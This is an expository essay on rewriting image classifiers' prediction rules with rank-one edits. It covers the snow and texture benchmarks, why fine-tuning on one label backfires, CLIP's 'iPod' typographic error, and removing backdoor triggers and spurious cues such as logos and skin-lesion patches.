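Santurkar and colleagues built a benchmark to see whether the snow result was typical, using the same restyling procedure they use to find prediction rules. It covers VGG and ResNet classifiers, some trained on ImageNet and others on Places365, a collection of photographs sorted by type of place. Each task combines a concept with one of eight textures, as in wooden wheels or a snowy road. The textures are autumn trees, snowy ground, wood, fur, black and white, flowers, graffiti and gravel. *Edit at your own risk* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) later reused the released material to build 136 tasks from these textures and 17 concepts, including road, grass, sea, table and person.

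In the original benchmark, a task runs as follows.

1. The researchers pick a target class at random from those that contain the concept and take three or ten exemplars from it, such as three cars with their wheels turned to wood.
2. They edit the classifier with these exemplars, or fine-tune it on the altered images and their labels.
3. They gather all the other altered images that contain the concept, whatever their class. They use 30% of these to choose the settings of each method and 70% to measure the result.
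4. They repeat the measurement with versions of the texture that the exemplars didn't contain, such as wood from other photographs.

"Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules" reports results for the target class separately from results for the other classes. If cars are the target class, a method that only teaches the network to recognise cars with wooden wheels will do well on that class but fail on scooters with wooden wheels.

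The measure of success, errors corrected, leaves out images that the classifier got wrong even before the alteration, since nobody can blame the wooden wheels for those. Let $D$ be the altered images whose originals the classifier labelled correctly, and let $N_{\text{pre}}$ and $N_{\text{post}}$ be the numbers of mistakes on $D$ before and after the change to the network. Then

$$\text{errors corrected} = \frac{N_{\text{pre}}(D) - N_{\text{post}}(D)}{N_{\text{pre}}(D)}.$$

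Suppose a classifier labels 200 pictures of vehicles correctly, but fails on 40 of them when the wheels are changed to wood. If it fails on 28 after an edit, the edit's score is the share of errors corrected, $(40-28)/40 = 30\%$. If it fails on 46 after fine-tuning, the score is $-15\%$. The score can't exceed 100%, but it has no fixed lower limit. If the classifier starts with only four errors, four more bring the score to $-100\%$.

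The score is a net figure, so an edit that leaves 28 mistakes may have corrected 12 and added none, or corrected 20 and added eight. The score also sounds larger than the same change expressed as accuracy. In the example, a score of 30% corresponds to a rise of only six points in accuracy on the altered images, from 80% to 86%.

The number of mistakes to correct depends heavily on the class and the texture. Restyling grass made a VGG16 25% less accurate on "croquet ball" but did not reduce its accuracy on "collie". Giving plants a floral texture hurt accuracy on "damselfly" by 15% more than giving them a snowy one. The mistakes in a task about grass therefore come from the classes that rely on grass, and the task provides little information about the other classes.

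### Results on the target class and on other classes

Editing and fine-tuning both corrected a good share of the errors on the target class, including errors on unseen versions of the texture. On the other classes, editing often corrected more than 20% of the errors, even with only three exemplars, and it also helped with unseen versions of the texture. Fine-tuning typically caused more errors than it fixed on those classes.

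This is the main evidence that an edit can change how a network treats a concept rather than a class. The effect is only partial, because an edit that corrects 20% of the errors leaves the other 80%, whereas a network that treated wooden wheels exactly like standard ones would make none of these errors. These figures are averages, and results vary a lot between tasks. The paper's appendix breaks them down by concept and by texture.

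The tests with unseen textures rule out the possibility that the edit merely stored the grain pattern of one photograph of wood, because such an edit would have failed on other kinds of wood. They don't show that the edit works on wood in general, because someone chose the unseen samples to illustrate the same texture, and they may be more alike than the wooden wheels found in the street.

### Why training on one label backfires

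Fine-tuning on altered cars could have taught the network to ignore the wood. To see why it tends not to, consider the last layer of the network, which global fine-tuning also changes. This layer gives each class $j$ the score $z_j = w_j \cdot h$, where $h$ is the list of features for the image and $w_j$ is the list of weights for the class. The network turns the scores into probabilities $p_j$, and fine-tuning minimises $-\log p_y$ for the correct label $y$. One step of gradient descent, with step size $\eta$, changes the weights by

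$$\Delta w_j = \eta\,(\mathbb{1}[j=y] - p_j)\,h,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[j=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. For a different image with features $h'$, the scores then change by

$$\Delta z'_j = \eta\,(\mathbb{1}[j=y] - p_j)\,(h \cdot h').$$

In a VGG16 or a ResNet, the features entering the last layer are never negative, so $h \cdot h'$ isn't either. If every training image has the label "police van", each step raises the "police van" score and lowers all other scores on practically every image. The shift is greatest for images whose features resemble those of the training images, and these include images of other vehicles in snow.

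Suppose the network gives the snowy police van a probability of 0.2 for "police van", 0.7 for "snowplough" and 0.1 for "school bus". If $\eta\,(h\cdot h')$ equals 1 for each of two photographs of school buses in snow, a single step changes their scores for the three classes by +0.8, −0.7 and −0.1.

| Photograph | Police van | Snowplough | School bus | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus A, before | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | Snowplough |
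| Bus A, after | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 | Police van |
| Bus B, before | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 | School bus |
| Bus B, after | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.4 | Police van |

The step weakens the link between snow and snowploughs, but Bus A goes from one wrong label to another, and Bus B, which the network had recognised, is now mislabelled. A smaller step wouldn't correct Bus A's label, because "police van" already ranks above "school bus" by the time "snowplough" drops below it.

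Real fine-tuning takes many steps and also changes earlier layers, so the arithmetic is only a simplification. Local fine-tuning does not change the last layer, but it minimises the same error, which pushes the features of snowy images towards those that lead the later layers to predict "police van". Santurkar and colleagues saw this kind of link in a separate test, in which a fine-tuned network came to associate a written word with the training label.

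Fine-tuning on more exemplars from the target class, or allowing a larger drop in accuracy on ordinary images, often made the networks even worse on the other classes. This is what one would expect if the labels are the cause, since each additional image labeled "car" trains the network further toward predicting "car". Altered images from many classes would remove this bias, but the engineer would then need examples of every class that the repair should reach.

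The comparison between editing and fine-tuning is fair for an engineer who has pictures of only one class, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning fails in general. Editing also differs from fine-tuning in two ways, because it matches features instead of labels and restricts the change to a rank-one matrix. Finding out which difference matters requires testing them separately.

### Exemplars, rank and mask

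Using ten exemplars instead of three mostly strengthened each method's existing effects, so editing corrected more errors. But if all ten exemplars are altered cars, they still share the features of a car, so exemplars from ten different classes would probably help more. The benchmark doesn't test this because it was designed to measure how well an edit made from a single class generalizes to others.

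When Santurkar and colleagues removed the rank restriction and let the method change the layer's weights in any direction, it corrected fewer errors on both the target class and the others. They argue that the restriction prevents overfitting to the few exemplars. This is plausible, because an unrestricted layer can match the features of three particular cars in a way that depends on their paint or background. The result also shows that matching features instead of labels isn't enough to produce the full benefit.

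Brown and colleagues asked whether the rank-one edit needs its derived direction. They added a low-rank matrix $UV^\top$ to the layer and trained both $U$ and $V$ by gradient descent from random values. Like rewriting, their version matches the features of the altered image to those of the original, but it doesn't compute the key statistics $C$. From their comparison on a VGG16 and a vision transformer, they conclude that much of the effectiveness of rewriting comes from the rank restriction alone.

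If so, the associative-memory theory behind the method is less important for correcting errors than its derivation suggests. This conclusion is uncertain, though, because the rewriting method in Brown and colleagues' comparison may have been weaker than the original. They wrote their own version and mistakenly subtracted the average key before computing $C$. The resulting matrix no longer records the direction that all keys share, so the edit can more easily affect unrelated parts of the image. They suspect that the mistake made little difference, because nearby normalisation layers keep the averages small. But in a network that applies ReLU after normalising, the features are non-negative and their average is positive.

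The researchers also found that the results of both low-rank methods varied considerably with the random starting values. They ran each edit about ten times and kept the best result. A single edit, made without test images for comparing runs, would probably give somewhat worse results than those published.

In an ablation, Santurkar and colleagues got better results when they dropped the mask and matched features over the whole image, which is surprising because the edit should affect only wheels. They suggest that this has a regularising effect, because the locations without a wheel constrain the layer to keep its old behaviour.

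The paper offers this as a hypothesis, but a second explanation fits the result equally well. Wooden wheels can also disturb the features at the car door. With a mask, the method ignores that disturbance, while matching features over the whole image helps repair it. Matching features near the wheels but not far from them could distinguish the two explanations. If most of the gain remained, repairing the surroundings would be the better explanation.

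### How the benchmark's design affects the result

Several choices in the benchmark favour a good score, although they don't all favour editing over fine-tuning.

The researchers excluded by hand any concept essential to a label, such as restyled dogs in pictures of poodles. This is reasonable, since an edit can't restore information that the alteration has destroyed, but it means that the average covers only edits that somebody has already judged sensible. An engineer who rewrites a concept for all 1,000 classes can't exclude the awkward classes, so the edit will affect them too. Brown and colleagues left such pairs of concept and label in.

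The choice of settings is a bigger concern. The researchers chose the layer, step size and other settings by performance on the 30% of altered images set aside for this purpose, which included classes other than the target. The method therefore had some indirect information about the classes it was supposed to reach without examples. An engineer with only three pictures of cars couldn't choose settings this way. Fine-tuning had the same advantage and still caused more errors than it fixed, which makes its negative result more convincing. The published figures for editing are closer to what the method can achieve with good settings than to what a first attempt would achieve.

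The snow photographs partly answer this objection, because their settings came from the altered images. But the released concepts and textures include road and snowy ground, so the researchers may have tuned the method on a close imitation of the snow task.

The researchers also accepted only settings that lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by at most 0.25 percentage points, and left the classifier unedited where no setting met this condition. On ImageNet's 50,000 test images, that allows 125 additional mistakes. The limit keeps the most damaging edits out of the average. The appendix plots the full trade-off between accuracy and errors corrected, and the researchers report that the exact limit made no significant difference. A careful engineer would apply a similar limit, since anyone who still has the test set can easily check overall accuracy.

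The most serious weakness is that nearly all the images were made with style transfer, which leaves traces of its own. These traces appear in both the exemplars and the test images, whatever their class. An edit that corrects errors on wooden scooters may therefore have taught the network to handle wood, or to handle the smeared patterns that style transfer leaves behind. Testing on unseen versions of the texture can't distinguish these explanations, because the same style-transfer model applies them. A fairly simple control would be to make an edit with wooden wheels and test it on furry ones. If it corrected nearly as many errors there, the traces would be the more likely cause.

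The snow test avoids this weakness because, although its exemplar was artificial, its test images were 130 photographs of actual snow, which contain no traces of style transfer for the edit to rely on. These photographs matter more than their number suggests, because almost all the other evidence for reach across classes comes from pictures that were artificially made, like the exemplars.

### Later tests on other networks and photographs

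The obvious next step is to repeat the snow test on newer networks with more photographs, again using exemplars from one class and test images from others. The later studies are similar, but each changes the most important part of the test.

Brown and colleagues used the snow photographs on a VGG16, and the restyled images on both a VGG16 and a vision transformer. As they moved the weights gradually from the original VGG16 to one with a learned rank-one edit, accuracy on vehicles in snow rose, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures generally fell. So a method closely related to the 2021 one also improves recognition of vehicles in real snow. For the restyled images, however, they took ten training pictures from every class with enough material. Each test image therefore had training images with the same label, which makes the task easier than the original one. They acknowledge this,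 and list as an open question whether their simpler low-rank method would work on classes absent from its training pictures.

*Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* reports a result with the same difficulty. A feature-matching method modelled on the 2021 edit gained 14 to 21 points on the snow photographs in three vision transformers, but it used reference images for each class.

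The largest collection of real photographs comes from Yang and colleagues' 2024 study of vision transformers. They gathered 2,354 Flickr pictures that a vision transformer tended to get wrong and sorted them into 16 groups by the kind of mistake, such as volleyballs labelled "basketball". They then corrected the network on one picture at a time and measured its accuracy on the rest of the group. Most methods corrected the chosen picture nearly every time, but extending the correction to the rest of the group without disturbing unrelated images was much harder. A version of the rank-one method from language models showed only limited promise.

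This experiment doesn't show how well rewriting generalises, because all the pictures in the volleyball group have the same correct label, and a network that simply leans towards "volleyball" scores well. The same bias made fine-tuning fail on other classes in the 2021 benchmark. The edits also started from a picture and its label, with no matching picture in which the troublesome feature had been replaced. The rank-one method therefore had no familiar concept to copy, and the researchers applied it to one fixed layer near the end of the network. Its poor results suggest that the form of the update isn't enough without a good exemplar.

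Yang and colleagues, who use rank-one edits to repair corrupted models, argue that edits like the snow one face two structural problems. One is that the new concept may not have appeared in the network's training data. The snow key can then have a component that is missing from every key in the statistics $C$, and the edit can't be properly separated from what the layer already does.

The strict form of this problem can't arise where the formula applies, because the formula requires sampled keys that span the whole feature space. A milder form is more plausible, in which snow depends on directions that ordinary images use very little. $C^{-1}$ magnifies those directions, so small errors in the statistics become large errors in the edit. ImageNet does contain snow, however, so the gap in the network's training data is cars in snow rather than snow itself.

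Their other argument concerns the number of exemplars. Suppose that the average squared error in estimating a key from $m$ samples is at most $\delta/m$, where $\delta$ measures how much the new images vary. To bring this bound below $\varepsilon^2$, one needs

$$m \geq \frac{\delta}{\varepsilon^2},$$

so halving the tolerated error takes four times as many samples. Yang and colleagues present this number as necessary. But an upper bound on the error shows only that so many samples are enough, and fewer may do. The single police van suggests that fewer sometimes do. The inequality is still a useful reminder that snow varies, from fresh powder to grey slush, and that one patch of texture is a rough estimate of all of it.

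To avoid both problems, they edit networks that met the unwanted feature during training. In one experiment they planted a trigger, a small pattern that makes the network give a label the attacker chose. On ImageNet the trigger succeeded 87% of the time. Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on one cleaned picture lowered this only to 80%, while a rank-one edit of the final feature layer, also from one picture, lowered it to 3%. They edited another network, which had learned the trigger in several positions, using the trigger at the bottom right. The trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 6% there, and to between 9% and 10% at the three other positions they tested.

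These edits reach well beyond their one example, and much further than fine-tuning does, in a newer network than VGG16. But their target was easier, because a planted trigger is the same pattern every time and the network has learned to treat it as a single thing. Snow on a road has no fixed shape, and there is no comparable reason for the network to represent all of it along one direction.

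## Can a rewrite make a classifier ignore a misleading cue?

The method used in the snow edit to restore lost evidence can also remove misleading evidence. Some cues are additions to a scene, such as a sticker, a watermark or a written word. To make a classifier ignore such a cue, an engineer pairs a picture that contains it with a copy that doesn't. The edit makes the layer produce the same value for the first picture as it already produces for the copy.

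This value comes from a picture without the cue, rather than being a list of zeros. A blank sheet of paper still has features, and the later layers learned to process plain surfaces during training. They may never have received an output of zero at that spot, so the effect of zeros would be hard to predict.

### A note that reads "iPod"

OpenAI's CLIP learned from images paired with captions. It turns each image or text into a list of numbers, all of the same length, and training made the lists of matching pairs similar. To use CLIP as a classifier, one encodes every class name and picks the name whose list is closest to the image's. Goh (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found units in CLIP that respond to the same thing in photographs, drawings and writing, so a written word can act much like the object it names. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously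 known only from humans* describes an apple that CLIP labelled an iPod because of a handwritten note, and a dog that it labelled a pizza because the picture contained the word "pizza".

*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* reproduces the attack with six household objects: a teapot, a mug, a flower pot, a roll of toilet paper, a vase and a wine bottle. The researchers photographed each one plain, with a blank piece of paper attached, and with a paper that read "iPod". A CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network recognised the objects with blank paper attached, but labelled all six "iPod" when the paper had the word on it. The blank paper is a control showing that the word causes the error, not the paper or the part of the object it hides.

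Santurkar and colleagues then tried two versions of the edit, each with a single exemplar. The first used a photograph of the teapot with the handwritten note, and the second used an ImageNet picture of a can opener with the word typed on it. They made the matching original for each by covering the word with a white patch. They edited the last layer that the rule for residual networks permits, with the same number of steps and step size as in the snow edit, and again without a mask. Either exemplar corrected all six errors.

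The can opener exemplar gives better evidence than the teapot, because none of the six test objects is a can opener and the edit had to carry over from typed text to handwriting. With the teapot exemplar, one of the six objects isn't new. Six pictures are also very few, since a method that corrected only 61% of such pictures would still correct all six about once in 20 tries.

Global fine-tuning on the same example also corrected most of the errors, but it had two side effects. The network came to associate the word "iPod" with "teapot", the label of the training picture, and it became less accurate on photographs of real iPods. The first effect reflects the same bias towards the training label that made fine-tuning fail on other classes in the 2021 benchmark. The second occurs because fine-tuning can reduce the error by lowering the score for "iPod" in general, not only when the score comes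 from the written word.

CLIP's original answer was arguably not a mistake. The photograph shows both a teapot and the word "iPod", and the classifier has to choose one label from a list in which no label covers both. Since CLIP compares images with text, a written word that exactly matches a label is strong evidence by CLIP's standard. The word is also sometimes useful, as on the packaging of an actual iPod. An engineer who maps the word to a blank surface is choosing to have the labels refer to objects and not to writing.

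Santurkar and colleagues tested only the word "iPod", and their published code names no other, so it is unclear whether the edit suppresses that one word or writing in general. An attacker can get around a one-word edit by writing "pizza" instead, but a network that ignores all writing may also lose the ability to recognize street signs and wine labels. Testing the edited network on a few photographs of dogs with the word "pizza" would have been enough to find out which it does. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*, target written words in general by disabling the parts of a vision transformer that pass on information about text.

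### What the layer stops passing on

The algebra of the rank-one edit gives a prediction about the other words. Let $k$ be the key at some location without the cue, and suppose that the cue adds a vector $w$ to it, whatever the background. The edited layer should then satisfy

$$W_1(k + w) = W_0k \quad \text{for every ordinary key } k.$$

With $W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda d^\top$, this becomes

$$W_0w + \Lambda\,(d^\top k) + \Lambda\,(d^\top w) = 0.$$

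If the direction $d$ is at right angles to the ordinary keys, the middle term is zero. The remaining terms give $\Lambda = -W_0w/(d^\top w)$, and the edited weights are

$$W_1 = W_0\left(I - \frac{w\,d^\top}{d^\top w}\right).$$

The bracket subtracts the cue's component from a key, and the old weights process the rest, so $W_1w = 0$. The location as a whole still produces the value of a blank surface, but the part the cue added now contributes nothing.

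Now take a second word. Suppose that "iPod" adds $s + i$ to the key, where $s$ stands for writing in general and $i$ for this word, and that "pizza" adds $s + p$. If the edit's direction responds to both words equally, the layer's output for the second word's component changes from $W_0(s+p)$ to

$$W_0(s + p) - W_0(s + i) = W_0p - W_0i.$$

The edit removes the part for writing in general but leaves the part specific to "pizza". It also subtracts the contribution of "iPod" from a picture that doesn't contain that word. If the direction doesn't respond to "pizza", nothing changes. Either way, a rank-one edit made from one word should leave an attack with another word at least partly intact. This prediction is rough, because a real note also hides what is behind it, and the earlier layers don't simply add its features to those of the background.

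### Cues that a network learned in training

Yang and colleagues, who removed planted triggers with rank-one edits, also used such edits on cues that go with the correct label. They blended a half-transparent Firefox logo into half of the airplane training pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and into 60% of the ImageNet training pictures of tench, a freshwater fish. They left the labels unchanged, and both ResNet-18 networks learned to use the logo as evidence for these classes.

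In a third case, the misleading cue was already in the dataset. ISIC is a collection of photographs of skin lesions, and some of the benign lesions have coloured patches stuck to the skin beside them. A classifier trained to separate benign from malignant lesions learned to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion was benign. For the exemplars, Yang and colleagues covered the patches by hand with skin from elsewhere in the photograph.

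The measure of dependence is the difference between two accuracies on pictures of the affected class:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy with the cue} - \text{accuracy without the cue}.$$

A network that ignores the cue has a gap of zero. Unlike the word "iPod", the logo and the patches help the classifier reach the right answer, so a successful edit usually lowers accuracy on pictures with the cue. The table gives the results for the best version of the edit, which also selects the layer to change.

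| Data and network | Cleaned pictures used | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue | Gap (points) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | – | 94.42% | 100.00% | 5.58 | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 20 | 88.97% | 99.62% | 10.65 | 93.47% |
| CIFAR-10, edited | 1 | 94.29% | 96.15% | 1.86 | 92.93% |
| CIFAR-10, edited | 20 | 94.30% | 94.42% | 0.12 | 93.99% |
| ImageNet, original | – | 81.25% | 91.66% | 10.41 | 69.04% |
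| ImageNet, fine-tuned | 20 | 64.58% | 74.99% | 10.41 | 68.18% |
| ImageNet, edited | 1 | 81.66% | 85.83% | 4.17 | 67.50% |
| ImageNet, edited | 20 | 81.25% | 83.33% | 2.08 | 68.94% |
| Skin lesions, original | – | 61.50% | 87.50% | 26.00 | 79.00% |
| Skin lesions, fine-tuned | 20 | 53.00% | 64.50% | 11.50 | 80.50% |
| Skin lesions, edited | 10 | 61.00% | 62.50% | 1.50 | 80.00% |

The gap means little without the accuracy, because a classifier that is always wrong also has a gap of zero. P-ClArC, an older method in the comparison, suppresses the part of the features that it associates with the cue. On CIFAR-10 it left a gap of 0.23 points, but the network recognised only 17% of the airplanes, with or without the logo. The edits in the table closed most of the gap and kept accuracy without the cue within about half a point of its original level.

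A single cleaned picture removed about two thirds of the gap on CIFAR-10 and somewhat more than half on ImageNet, but it lowered overall accuracy on ImageNet by 1.54 points. That would be about 770 additional mistakes on the standard test set of 50,000 pictures, whereas the 2021 benchmark allowed 125. Yang and colleagues accepted a loss of up to 7 points for these edits, so their method was allowed to lose much more accuracy than Santurkar and colleagues' method. With 20 cleaned pictures, the loss on ImageNet was only 0.10 points, so the main benefit of the additional pictures was fewer side effects.

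### How many pictures are behind these figures?

Yang and colleagues don't report the size of their test sets, but most of the ImageNet percentages for tench are multiples of 1/48 (81.25% is 39/48, 83.33% is 40/48, and 91.66% is 44/48), which suggests that they tested 48 pictures of tench. The standard test set has only 50 pictures of each class, so the tench set can't have been much larger. If it had 48, the original gap of 10.41 points was five pictures, and the final gap of 2.08 points was one. An improvement of four pictures in one class is weak evidence.

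The skin-lesion figures are all multiples of half a point, which is consistent with 200 pictures in each set. With sets of that size, the gap fell from 52 pictures to three. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large fall, but with so few pictures, the remaining gap of 1.5 points can't be distinguished from a gap of zero or five points. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test pictures per class. If the researchers used them all, the gap fell from about 56 pictures to one.

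They repeated the experiment with a second logo, a phoenix. With 20 cleaned pictures, the accuracy gap fell from 2.48 to 0.74 points on CIFAR-10 and from 18.75 to 2.83 on ImageNet, so the method isn't limited to one logo. However, the ImageNet result for a single cleaned picture is inconsistent. The paper lists accuracy as 93.35% without the logo and 86.42% with it, but reports the 6.93-point decrease as an increase. If both accuracies are right, the edit overcorrected, and the network still depends on the logo, but as evidence against tench. A misprint seems more likely, since the original network recognised only 77.08% of the pictures without the logo.

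The skin lesions are the most realistic of these cases, and they show how limited the repair can be. The edited classifier treats benign lesions with and without patches almost alike, but only because it got worse on those with patches. It still calls 39% of the benign lesions without patches malignant, as it did before. The edit stopped the classifier from using patches as a reason to call a lesion benign, but didn't give it a better way to recognize benign lesions. This may still protect patients, because a patch beside a malignant lesion should no longer make the lesion look benign. The comparison covers only benign lesions, however, so the direct test would be to add patches to photographs of malignant ones.

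The main practical limit is that someone must first identify the cue and supply pictures with and without it, as Yang, Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge in *Dynamic Model Editing for Efficient Correction*, an earlier version of the paper. The engineer doesn't have to outline the cue exactly, because the edit compares whole images. But for the skin lesions, someone had to notice the patches and paint them over.

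The same researchers also tested a milder fault on BlockMNIST, in which every picture contains a handwritten digit and a meaningless block above or below it. The original network classified 99.17% of the pictures correctly, but explanations of its decisions assigned some weight to the block. An edit made using one cleaned picture reduced a measure of this weight by about a third, from 3.60 to 2.42, and left accuracy at 99.03%.

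### Other positions and strengths of the same trigger

An edit that removes a cue is more useful if it also works on versions of the cue that the exemplar didn't contain. The trigger experiments test this. In the position test, an edit made with the trigger at the bottom right also worked at the three other positions tested, and it cost only 0.38 points of overall accuracy. A second test varied how visible the trigger was. At a visibility of $\varphi$, the pixels of the marked region are a mixture:

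$$\varphi \cdot \text{trigger} + (1 - \varphi)\cdot\text{original picture}.$$

Yang and colleagues used one picture with the trigger at a visibility of 0.5 and compared the edit with patching, a method that disables units associated with the trigger.

| Visibility | Trigger's success rate, original | After patching | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95.15% | 30.84% | 6.84% |
| 0.5 (exemplar) | 95.29% | 26.86% | 5.17% |
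| 0.7 | 97.81% | 32.42% | 7.65% |
| 1.0 | 99.21% | 37.19% | 7.91% |

The edit cost 1.64 points of overall accuracy, and patching cost 3.24.

The algebra above predicts both kinds of transfer. If a fainter trigger adds $0.6w$ to the key instead of $w$, the edited layer still maps that component to zero, because $W_1(0.6w) = 0.6\,W_1w = 0$. Since a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every location, moving the trigger mostly moves the same key to another point of the grid. The real transfer is a little worse because blending also changes how much of the background shows through, and features near the edge of a picture differ from those in the middle.

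The test was easier because the training set contained the trigger at every position and visibility tested later, always with the same false label. Training therefore favored similar representations of all these versions, and the edit only had to find their common direction. The results are good evidence that an edit based on one example can remove a whole group of learned cues, but they don't show that it would remove a version absent from training, such as a rotated trigger.

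### Is a learned cue easier to correct than a new concept?

Yang and colleagues believe that their edits work well because the cue's key has no component outside the span of the stored keys, which is the set of all vectors that one can make by adding multiples of those keys. The key of an unfamiliar concept can have such a component, $r$, and the edit then damages the values of other keys. This was their objection to edits like the snow one. If the network has trained on pictures with the cue, however, the cue's key is one of the stored keys, so $r = 0$, and they conclude that the edit preserves the other values.

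The objection fails for a linear layer. Split the new key into a part inside the span and a remainder $r$ at right angles to it, so that $r^\top k_i = 0$ for every stored key $k_i$. Then consider the edit

$$W_1 = W_0 + (v_* - W_0k_*)\,\frac{r^\top}{r^\top r}.$$

For a stored key, the added term is zero, so $W_1k_i = W_0k_i$ and the stored value doesn't change. For the new key, $r^\top k_* = r^\top r$, so $W_1k_* = v_*$, as the engineer requested. A component outside the span therefore makes the existing keys easier to protect, contrary to the argument's conclusion.

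The same result follows from the proof in the paper's supplement. When the keys don't span the whole space, $C$ has no inverse, so the proof adds a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix to it. The component $r$ then contributes $r/\lambda$ to the edit's direction, and the proof shows that this vector is orthogonal to the stored keys. As $\lambda$ shrinks, $r/\lambda$ outweighs the other terms and the edit approaches the harmless one above.

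A key inside the span is harder to change without side effects. If $k_* = \sum_i \alpha_i k_i$, then

$$W_1k_* = \sum_i \alpha_i\,W_1k_i,$$

so the output for $k_*$ can change only if the output for at least one stored key changes too. If the cue's own key is in the list, it can be the only one to change, but only when no combination of the other keys produces it. Yang and colleagues don't check this. Their proof puts $k_*$ in the list and concludes that $k_*$ lies in the span, which is true by definition and doesn't protect the other keys.

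Adding the cue's key to the statistics doesn't even alter the edit. Where $C$ has an inverse, a standard identity, the Sherman–Morrison formula, gives

$$(C + k_*k_*^\top)^{-1}k_* = \frac{C^{-1}k_*}{1 + k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The right-hand side is a scalar multiple of the old direction, and $\Lambda$ compensates for the scalar, so every overlap factor stays the same. This is because the constraint already fixes the output for $k_*$, so including $k_*$ among the keys to preserve does not change the least-squares solution.

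### Where the harm can come from

The algebra protects only the stored keys. A new picture can contain the component $r$ for some other reason, and then the edit changes its output by

$$(v_* - W_0k_*)\,\frac{r^\top k}{r^\top r}.$$

The fraction can be very large when $r$ is short. For example, suppose a layer has three features, $W_0$ is the identity matrix, and the stored keys are $(1,0,0)$ for bare wall and $(0,1,0)$ for grass. An unfamiliar object on the wall gives the key $(1,0,0.1)$, so $r = (0,0,0.1)$. One edit removes the object by making this key produce the value of bare wall. Another makes the same key produce the value of grass, much as the snow edit gives snow the value of road. A later picture contains a wire fence on grass, with the key $(0,1,2)$.

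| Key | Original output | After removing the object | After replacing it with grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare wall (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Grass (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Object on wall (1, 0, 0.1) | (1, 0, 0.1) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Fence on grass (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 0) | (−20, 21, 0) |

Both edits preserve the stored values perfectly, and both apply 20 times the object's change to the fence. When the engineer only removes the object, the change is small because it equals the object's contribution. The fence disappears from the layer's output, which is a limited side effect. When the engineer replaces the object with grass, the change is as large as the difference between wall and grass, and multiplying it by 20 produces values that the later layers have never received.

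Yang and colleagues' conclusion is partly right, but not for the reason they give. Removing a cue can be safer than rewriting an unfamiliar concept as another one when the cue adds mainly the unfamiliar component, because a smaller contribution from the cue then requires a smaller change. If the cue also strengthens familiar features, the edit has to cancel those too, and a short $r$ multiplies that part of the change. In a real layer, the keys usually span the whole space, so the unfamiliar component is rare rather than absent and the multiplication is less extreme.

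They also claim that training on the cue reduces the number of examples needed, because the network's features for the cue approach the right key. The proof assumes that the training error includes a term measuring the distance between those features and the key. Ordinary classifier training has no such term, since it compares only predictions and labels. It is still plausible that the features often approach the key, since representing a logo in much the same way in every picture would help a network use it to predict "airplane".

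The experiments can't confirm this explanation, because the logo is also the same image every time. Yang and colleagues' test on Waterbirds helps to separate the two possibilities. In this dataset, birds are pasted onto backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land, so a classifier learns to rely on the background. This cue is present throughout training but varies from picture to picture. An edit using 10 cleaned pictures left overall accuracy at 87.7% and raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 62.90% to 69.18%. In the same comparison, fine-tuning reached 63.12%, and Group DRO, a training method designed for this problem, reached 63.60%.

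The edit was the best of these methods, but the worst combination still trailed the overall figure by 18.5 points, down from 24.8. For the logos, the same method with 20 cleaned pictures removed between 70% and 98% of the gap. The comparison is rough because the measures and the numbers of cleaned pictures differ, but it suggests that how uniform a cue looks matters at least as much as whether the network learned it in training. The word "iPod" fits this pattern too. It probably appeared in many of CLIP's training pictures, and its letters look much the same on a mug as on a vase.

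A fairer test would keep the concept fixed and vary only the training data. One could train two copies of a network, one with photographs of vehicles in snow and one without, and make the same snow edit in both. If the edit corrected a larger share of the first copy's errors on unseen vehicles, familiarity with the concept would be the likely cause.

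## Which layer should be edited?

The snow edit changed layer 12 of a VGG16, its last convolutional layer. The algebra works for any layer, but the result depends on what the keys there represent. If a patch of snow and the white door of a van produce the same key $k$, every edit gives them the same value, because $W_1k$ depends only on $k$. If the two keys are only close, the door usually has an overlap factor near 1, so it receives most of the snow edit.

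Such coincidences are common early in the network, where features represent edges and textures. Each key entering the second layer of a VGG16 covers a patch of three by three pixels, and at that size snow looks much like cloud, paper or white paint. These keys also have only 64 features, compared with 512 in the last convolutional layers, so there are fewer directions in which to separate snow from everything else. Later keys cover a large part of the picture and can distinguish white ground from a white van.

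The weakness of a late edit is that the snow may already have disturbed the features at the car's wheels and doors, and no edit can restore information that earlier layers have discarded. If an early layer did separate snow from other white surfaces, it would be the better place to edit, because every later layer would then receive the features of a dry road.

In fine-tuning experiments, the best depth depends on the problem. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, trained one block of layers at a time on a small labelled sample of changed pictures. The first block worked best for corrupted images, a middle block for unfamiliar kinds of a known class, such as new vegetables, and the last layer when a misleading cue had distorted the link between features and labels. The first block can adapt to a corruption such as noise without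 distinguishing it from anything else, because the noise covers the whole picture. An early edit is probably harder for snow, which covers only part of the picture.

### Depth in the 2021 experiments

Santurkar and colleagues compared layers of a VGG16 trained on ImageNet, using ten exemplars per edit and two textures, snow and graffiti. Editing deeper layers corrected more errors, on both the target class and the other classes. Local fine-tuning also tended to improve with depth on the target class, with the best results at the second-to-last layer, but it seemed to get worse with depth on the other classes.

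Fine-tuning's bias towards the training label probably explains this difference, since a late layer is closer to the class scores. Editing doesn't have this bias, so it can benefit from the clearer concepts in late layers.

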